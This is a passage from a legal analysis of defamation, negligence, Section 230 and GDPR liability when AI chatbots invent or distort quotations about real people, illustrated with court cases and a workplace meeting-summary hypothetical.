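Public figures must prove actual malice, which depends on what the defendant knew. A plaintiff suing a newspaper can question the reporter and editor who read the sentence before it appeared. Usually nobody at an AI company reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, and no court has treated the model as having a state of mind. Adams applied the existing rule that a plaintiff must "bring home" the knowledge to the people responsible for the publication. It isn't enough to show that the organization as a whole had the information.

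The people responsible for a model could be the engineers, the staff who handle complaints or the managers who approved the product. The engineers know that the model sometimes invents quotations, but not that it will invent this one. The complaints staff may know about this one but be unable to change the model. Google argued that letters to its legal department did not inform the people responsible for its AI. Adams was not ready to rule out the legal department, given how many people must be involved in managing such a product.

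A known error rate is probably not enough to prove recklessness, which requires serious doubts about the particular statement. A company that knew only the EBU's figure of 12% for answers with seriously wrong quotations would expect most answers to be acceptable. Cason likewise found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer Riehl received would probably be wrong.

The argument is stronger when the software has no source. If engineers know that their tool still writes quotations after failing to open a page, they know that nearly all of those quotations will be false. In Walters, the failure to open the link helped OpenAI because it warned Riehl. A plaintiff could use the same fact to argue that the program should have stopped, but he would still need evidence that someone at the company knew it kept going.

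Complaints can give a company more specific knowledge. Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck dated 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 statements he is suing over appeared on 14 August and the last on 17 October. He had also complained publicly in 2023 and 2024 about false claims by Bard, an earlier Google chatbot. In the Illinois case, James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, says that he complained in May 2025, that Google privately apologized, and that its AI summaries were still making false claims about him in September 2026.

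A complaint can be better evidence of what a company knew when the company runs a chatbot than when it publishes a newspaper. A newspaper has usually printed the statement before anyone complains, so the complaint can't show what its editors knew at the time. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so a complaint about one answer comes before the next. But the next answer may contain a different falsehood, and Google might know that its AI had invented one crime for Starbuck without knowing that it would invent another. Adams did not know what the letters said, but allowed the claim partly because they might have identified the statements in the suit.

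This difficulty would not arise if the model kept producing the same false quotation word for word. The company could block that sentence, and a jury could reasonably find the company reckless if it did nothing after seeing proof that the speaker never said it.

Starbuck also claims that Google designed its AI to harm him. His evidence is again the chatbot's output, which allegedly included an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but would not dismiss it before the parties had exchanged evidence. It seems unlikely to survive much longer without support from documents or employees, because chatbots often produce the confession that a user's questions suggest. Calvert (2026) also singles out this theory for discussion in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*.

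Adams also noted that invented sources can be evidence of actual malice. This makes sense for a human writer, who knows when they have invented a source. But a model can invent one without anyone at the company knowing, so the invention by itself shows little about what the company's employees thought.

### Negligence and the missing check

Private individuals generally need to prove only negligence, a lack of reasonable care. Walters also tried to prove negligence, arguing that OpenAI should not have released a system that it knew would make false statements about people. Cason answered that every publisher knows it can make mistakes, and that Walters's rule would make OpenAI liable for any error, however careful it had been. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and he didn't challenge an OpenAI expert who called the company's precautions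 industry-leading.

A misquoted plaintiff could call an expert to tell the jury that searching the transcript for each quotation was a specific precaution that was available and inexpensive but had not been taken.

American lawyers often explain negligence with a formula from the judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of a precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm it would prevent, and $L$ the size of that harm. Suppose the search costs a hundredth of a cent per summary, and that one summary in 100,000 contains a false quotation that the search would catch and that does $5,000 of damage. The expected harm is five cents per summary, or 500 times the cost of the search. The numbers are invented, and the true cost would include false alarms, such as quotations that a user wanted tidied. But the cost of computing is so small that the developer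 would need a better excuse than expense.

The developer could argue that its competitors don't check quotations either. Judge Cason measured OpenAI against the skill and care normal in its profession, and Goldman notes that a company as large as OpenAI practically sets its own standard. Outside libel law, common practice is not a complete defence. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, Judge Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. A court might follow Hand if it treated a chatbot as a product, or Cason if it treated the developer as a publisher.

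The developer could also say that the check wouldn't have helped. That is true if the model had no source, although the program could then have refused to quote. It is also true if the quotation was exact but taken out of context.

Companies have an incentive not to run the check, because they can then say they didn't know about the failed quotations, whereas running it and showing users those quotations anyway creates a record that they knew. Courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice, which partly offsets this incentive. But a plaintiff would have to show that the company skipped the check to avoid learning the truth, and not because it hadn't thought of it.

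### Harm

Walters conceded that the false accusation had caused him no actual damages. He also could not recover punitive damages, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction. Cason cited the lack of damages as a separate reason to rule for OpenAI.

Wolf River, a solar panel company, has a stronger claim. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that former customers said they cancelled after reading in Google's results that the company had settled a lawsuit over deceptive sales. The state had never sued Wolf River. The musician Ashley MacIsaac says he lost a concert because Google's AI wrongly linked him to criminal offences, Search Engine Journal reports. Starbuck's claim survived under Tennessee law because he alleged emotional distress, including fear of an attack on his family.

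Most misquotations would do less damage than an invented crime. Sharon Graham would struggle to show that she lost anything when Perplexity changed "savage" to "drastic". An invented admission of wrongdoing could do more damage, because readers tend to believe what people say against themselves.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating the provider or user of an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". A social network is therefore not liable for a libel that one of its users posts. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

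AI developers could argue that their models only rearrange other people's text at a user's request, much as a search engine does. The counterargument is that the model generates the wording. Nobody else provided the sentence accusing Walters of embezzlement, so OpenAI was at least partly responsible for creating it. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Google's motion against Starbuck did not rely on Section 230, and no appeals court appears to have settled the question.

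The law may protect an exact but misleading quotation better than a fair paraphrase. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016), a man found a Google result that placed the words "indecency with a child" next to his name. Google had joined the end of one entry in a list of court cases to the start of the next, which was his unrelated lawsuit. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because the words came from someone else's page. By that reasoning, an assistant that quoted the mayor's tax promise without its condition might be immune, since every word was hers. An assistant that reworded her promise might not be, because it would have written the sentence itself.

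The comparison is imperfect because a search result is visibly a fragment of another page, while an assistant puts the fragment into its own account of what the mayor said. The introductory phrase "the mayor promised" would be the developer's words even if the quotation were not.

### European routes

German courts have been more willing to treat a model's answer as the company's own statement. In a Munich case, Google's AI summary wrongly linked two publishing companies to suspected fraud. The summary drew on a warning notice about a different company, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). Google invoked the protection for search engines that only pass on what others have written. The court found that the summary combined material from several pages into an independent answer, according to PPC Land. After the publishers sent Google a formal warning, a search on 10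 February 2026 still returned much the same claims.

Google said in June that it would appeal the German ruling (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*, Reuters). In 2025, a Hamburg court issued an interim order against Elon Musk's company xAI over a false claim by its chatbot Grok about how a campaign group was funded. Neither case involved an invented quotation, but one could also violate the German right of personality.

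English law may be less helpful to a claimant, who must show serious harm to reputation. Tedone thinks this would be difficult if only a few users saw the statement and some of them doubted it. She also thinks it is unsettled who, if anyone, counts as the publisher of an AI's answer.

Data protection law avoids some of these obstacles. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. People can ask an organization to correct inaccurate data about them without showing damage to their reputation or proving what anyone there knew. A quotation attributed to a named person is information about that person, and whether she said it is usually a matter of fact.

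It is unclear what correction means for a chatbot that has no stored sentence to edit. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and said OpenAI had replied that it could block the information but not correct it. In 2025 noyb filed another complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man after ChatGPT said he had murdered two of his children, mixing the invented crime with real details such as his home town.

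Disclaimers have carried less weight under the GDPR than in Georgia. A task force of European data protection authorities concluded in 2024 that warning users about errors is useful but doesn't satisfy the duty of accuracy. The GDPR also requires countries to make exceptions for journalism, so a misquoted politician would usually have an easier GDPR claim against a chatbot's developer than against a newspaper.

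### Reporters and authors who republish

Under the common law of libel, someone who repeats a false statement is generally as responsible as the person who first made it. OpenAI told the court in the Walters case that its terms at the time also required users to check the text and "take ultimate responsibility for the content being published".

In the press cases, responsibility fell on the people whose names were on the work. New York Times editors faulted their reporter for the Poilievre quotation. Berlingske suspended its journalist, and Vandermeersch's employer suspended him. Rosenbaum had to find and explain the faulty quotations in his book. None of them is known to have received compensation from an AI company.

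There is a good reason for this beyond the companies' terms. Riehl saw ChatGPT's warnings, but readers of the Times saw only a quotation under a reporter's byline. Republishing removes the disclaimer and adds the newspaper's reputation for accuracy. It also solves the plaintiff's problem of proving publication, since thousands may read the article.

A newspaper is easier to sue for negligence, too. Its own rules on quotations show what a careful reporter does, and its reporter was in a position to check. A public figure would still have to prove actual malice, and a reporter who mistook a summary for a quotation was careless but didn't know the quotation was false. An editor who had already received a complaint about the tool would have less of an excuse.

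A reporter who files a model's misquotation shares the blame with everyone who made the mistake likely. If an editor tells her to use the tool, gives her no time to check it and publishes whatever she files, the editor is also at fault. A developer whose tool displays a paraphrase in quotation marks has also misled her, even if she should have known better.

### Invented quotations in court filings

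Courts treat misquotation by lawyers more strictly than libel law treats misquotation by journalists. In Noland v. Land of the Free (2025), a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. He had drafted the brief himself, used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and checked the result for errors with other AI tools, but he did not read it through before filing it. The court fined him $10,000 and published its decision as a warning.

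The lawyer said he hadn't known that such tools invent sources, but the court held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file. It did not need to find that he had meant to deceive anyone. It refused to award his opponents any legal fees over the false quotations, partly because they had not noticed them either.

Some lawyers say a false quotation was only a paraphrase. In Coomer v. Lindell (2025), a federal judge in Colorado asked a lawyer about misquoted cases, and he said he might have paraphrased and added the quotation marks by mistake. He did not admit to using AI until the judge asked him directly. She later fined him and a colleague $3,000 each.

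The defence would not have worked for much of the Noland brief, because many of the cited cases didn't discuss the subject they were cited for and a few did not exist. If a lawyer's invented sentence correctly states the holding of a real case, the client's argument is sound, and the change would be immaterial under a test like Masson's. But the false quotation still matters to a court, because lawyers argue over the exact words of a precedent and a judge may copy them into a ruling. California's rules of conduct separately forbid lawyers from knowingly misquoting the language of a decision. A fair paraphrase may be a reason for a smaller fine, but it doesn't excuse presenting the paraphrase as a quotation.

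### An admission in a meeting summary

Suppose a private bus company uses an AI tool to record and summarize its meetings. Priya, who schedules the buses, says at one meeting, "The drivers got the timetable late because I only received it on Friday morning." The summary quotes her as saying, "It was my fault that the drivers got the timetable late." Her colleague Tom, who missed the meeting, forwards the summary to the head of operations, who gives Priya a written warning.

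The quotation names her, reverses her explanation and has harmed her. As a private individual suing in the United States, she would normally have to prove negligence, and her chances would depend on whom she sued.

| | Developer | Employer | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it or he could have done | Searched the transcript for the quotation | Played the recording before warning her | Asked Priya or someone who was there |
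| Best defence | It supplied a tool and warned that it makes mistakes | It was an internal message with a proper business purpose | He passed on a work document in good faith |
| What would weaken the defence | Evidence that the check was cheap and that users had complained | Using the quotation after Priya disputed it | Evidence that he knew what she had really said |

The developer had the transcript, so it can't say the words were impossible to check. Its contract may make the bus company responsible for errors, but Priya never agreed to it. The warnings could still count against her if they led readers to doubt the summary. Section 230 probably wouldn't help the developer, because its own model wrote the sentence. Her case would be better than Walters's on the negligence evidence alone.

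Her employer did the direct damage and could have settled the dispute by playing the recording, but it may have the stronger libel defence. Some states hold that a message between employees of the same company isn't publication. Many others protect messages between people who share a legitimate interest in the subject, unless the sender abuses that protection. She may have a better claim under employment law, though in much of the United States an employer can discipline someone for a mistaken reason.

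Tom is the least to blame, since he had no particular reason to doubt the summary. He may also have a defence that the developer lacks, because Section 230 protects users as well as providers when they pass on content that someone else created. Courts have applied it to people who forwarded or reposted other people's messages. Nobody knows whether they would treat a model's summary the same way, and it would not cover anything Tom added himself, such as "Priya has finally admitted it." If he had attended the meeting and remembered Priya's explanation, forwarding the quotation without comment would be much worse morally, but Section 230 might still protect him.

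In the EU, Priya could start by asking her employer to correct the summary under the GDPR. The employer decides why and how to record meetings, so it would normally be responsible for the accuracy of her data, while the developer would usually process the data on the employer's behalf. She wouldn't need to prove negligence to get the correction, and could claim compensation if the error had caused her damage.

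In either place, Priya needs the recording. Many companies delete recordings after a few weeks but keep the summaries. If she learns about the quotation after the recording is deleted, the only written record of the meeting will be the summary in which she is blamed.
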